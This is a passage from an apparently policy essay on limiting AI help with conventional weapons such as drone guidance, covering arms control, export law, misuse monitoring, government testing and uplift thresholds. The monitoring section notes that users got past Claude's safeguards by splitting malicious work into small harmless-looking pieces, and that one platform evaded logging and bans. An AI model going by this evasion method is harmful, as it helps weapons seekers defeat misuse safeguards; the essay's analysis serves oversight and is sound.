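| Monitoring without a threshold | Catch real misuse, including kinds nobody predicted | Covers only the developer's own platform, often after help has been given |
| Government testing | Use secret information and military experts | Results may stay secret, and the government is also a customer |
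| Arms control and export law | Bind states and punish illegal sales | Software is easy to copy and hard to inspect |

**Arms control and export law.** Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, think arms control is unprepared for frontier models, so it may not be enough to rely on the lawyers and diplomats who already deal with missiles and armed drones. Inspectors verify treaties by measuring physical things. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, for example, they measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument can show what a language model will do or whether a country has copied it. Private companies also lead AI development, and models change faster than diplomats negotiate.

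Fujimoto and Benz see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information about their military AI without agreeing to limits. Such measures might reduce the risk of war through misunderstanding, but they wouldn't affect terrorists who use chatbots.

Export law applies to companies and smugglers, and American rules already cover some military information as well as hardware. But these rules are difficult to enforce even for physical goods that pass through customs. Bondar finds that, despite sanctions, more than half of the 705 AI-related components identified in Russian drones came from companies headquartered in the United States. Stopping the spread of a downloadable model would be even harder.

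One option is to monitor use without setting a threshold, which is roughly what Anthropic does now. Monitoring found real weapons projects, which no simulator could have done, and Anthropic did not have to define an unacceptable score. But users hid their aims by dividing the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. In a separate hacking case, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent once the user broke the work up.

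Some conversations are also hard to review afterwards. One platform in the biology cases accessed Claude through a service that kept no record of what users wrote, and its operator regained access within days of a ban. Developers cannot learn from monitoring about an ability that nobody has misused yet.

In November 2024, NIST, the US federal standards agency, announced a taskforce called TRAINS to test AI for national security risks, and named "conventional military capabilities" among its subjects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, leads the taskforce. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), its members by March 2026 included the Departments of War, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

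In May, NIST (2026) said that developers often provide CAISI with models that have reduced or no safeguards, and that new agreements allow testing in classified settings. These conditions are good for measuring what a model can do rather than what it refuses to do. Officials can compare the results with what they know about hostile programmes, while developers know the model and can see suspicious users. An article in Time argues that officials and developers should work in joint teams with security clearances, because neither group can see the whole threat.

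No TRAINS results on conventional weapons appear to be public, so it's unclear how much of this testing has happened. The Department of War has conflicting interests, since it may want to buy a model that is dangerously good at guiding drones. Other governments have little reason to rely on secret American results. Government testing is probably the best option for questions about hostile states, but the public can check less of it than of Anthropic's own study.

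The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) shows that a full threshold has to specify who gets the help, how much more they can do with it, and what other resources the model is compared with. A drone threshold might be met when a small team with ordinary programming skills and a commercial drone succeeds at a hard guidance task at least twice as often with the new model as with the best open-weight model.

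If 35% of teams succeed with the new closed model and 15% with the open-weight one, the closed model reaches this threshold. If a better open-weight model comes out a month later and 30% of teams succeed with it, the closed model falls below the threshold, though attackers are better equipped than before. A fixed baseline would avoid this drop, but it would keep safeguards in place after they had stopped making much difference.

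A developer that set such a threshold today would have to guess the numbers, and one with defence customers would have a commercial reason to guess high. An intermediate warning level, which the LessWrong post proposes for biology, would suit conventional weapons better for now. A model would reach this level if there were signs that it was removing one of an attacker's bottlenecks, such as reliable hits on a moving vehicle in simulation. The developer would then be committed to running an uplift trial, telling the government and reviewing its classifiers, but not to withholding the model.

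Anthropic could adopt a warning level without waiting for new research, because it already has the tests. Other developers would first have to build their own or persuade Anthropic to share its tests. A full threshold would make sense if the trial then found a large uplift for small groups and open-weight models remained well behind. If the uplift were small, or anyone could get the same help from a free model, developers would do better to put the effort into biology.
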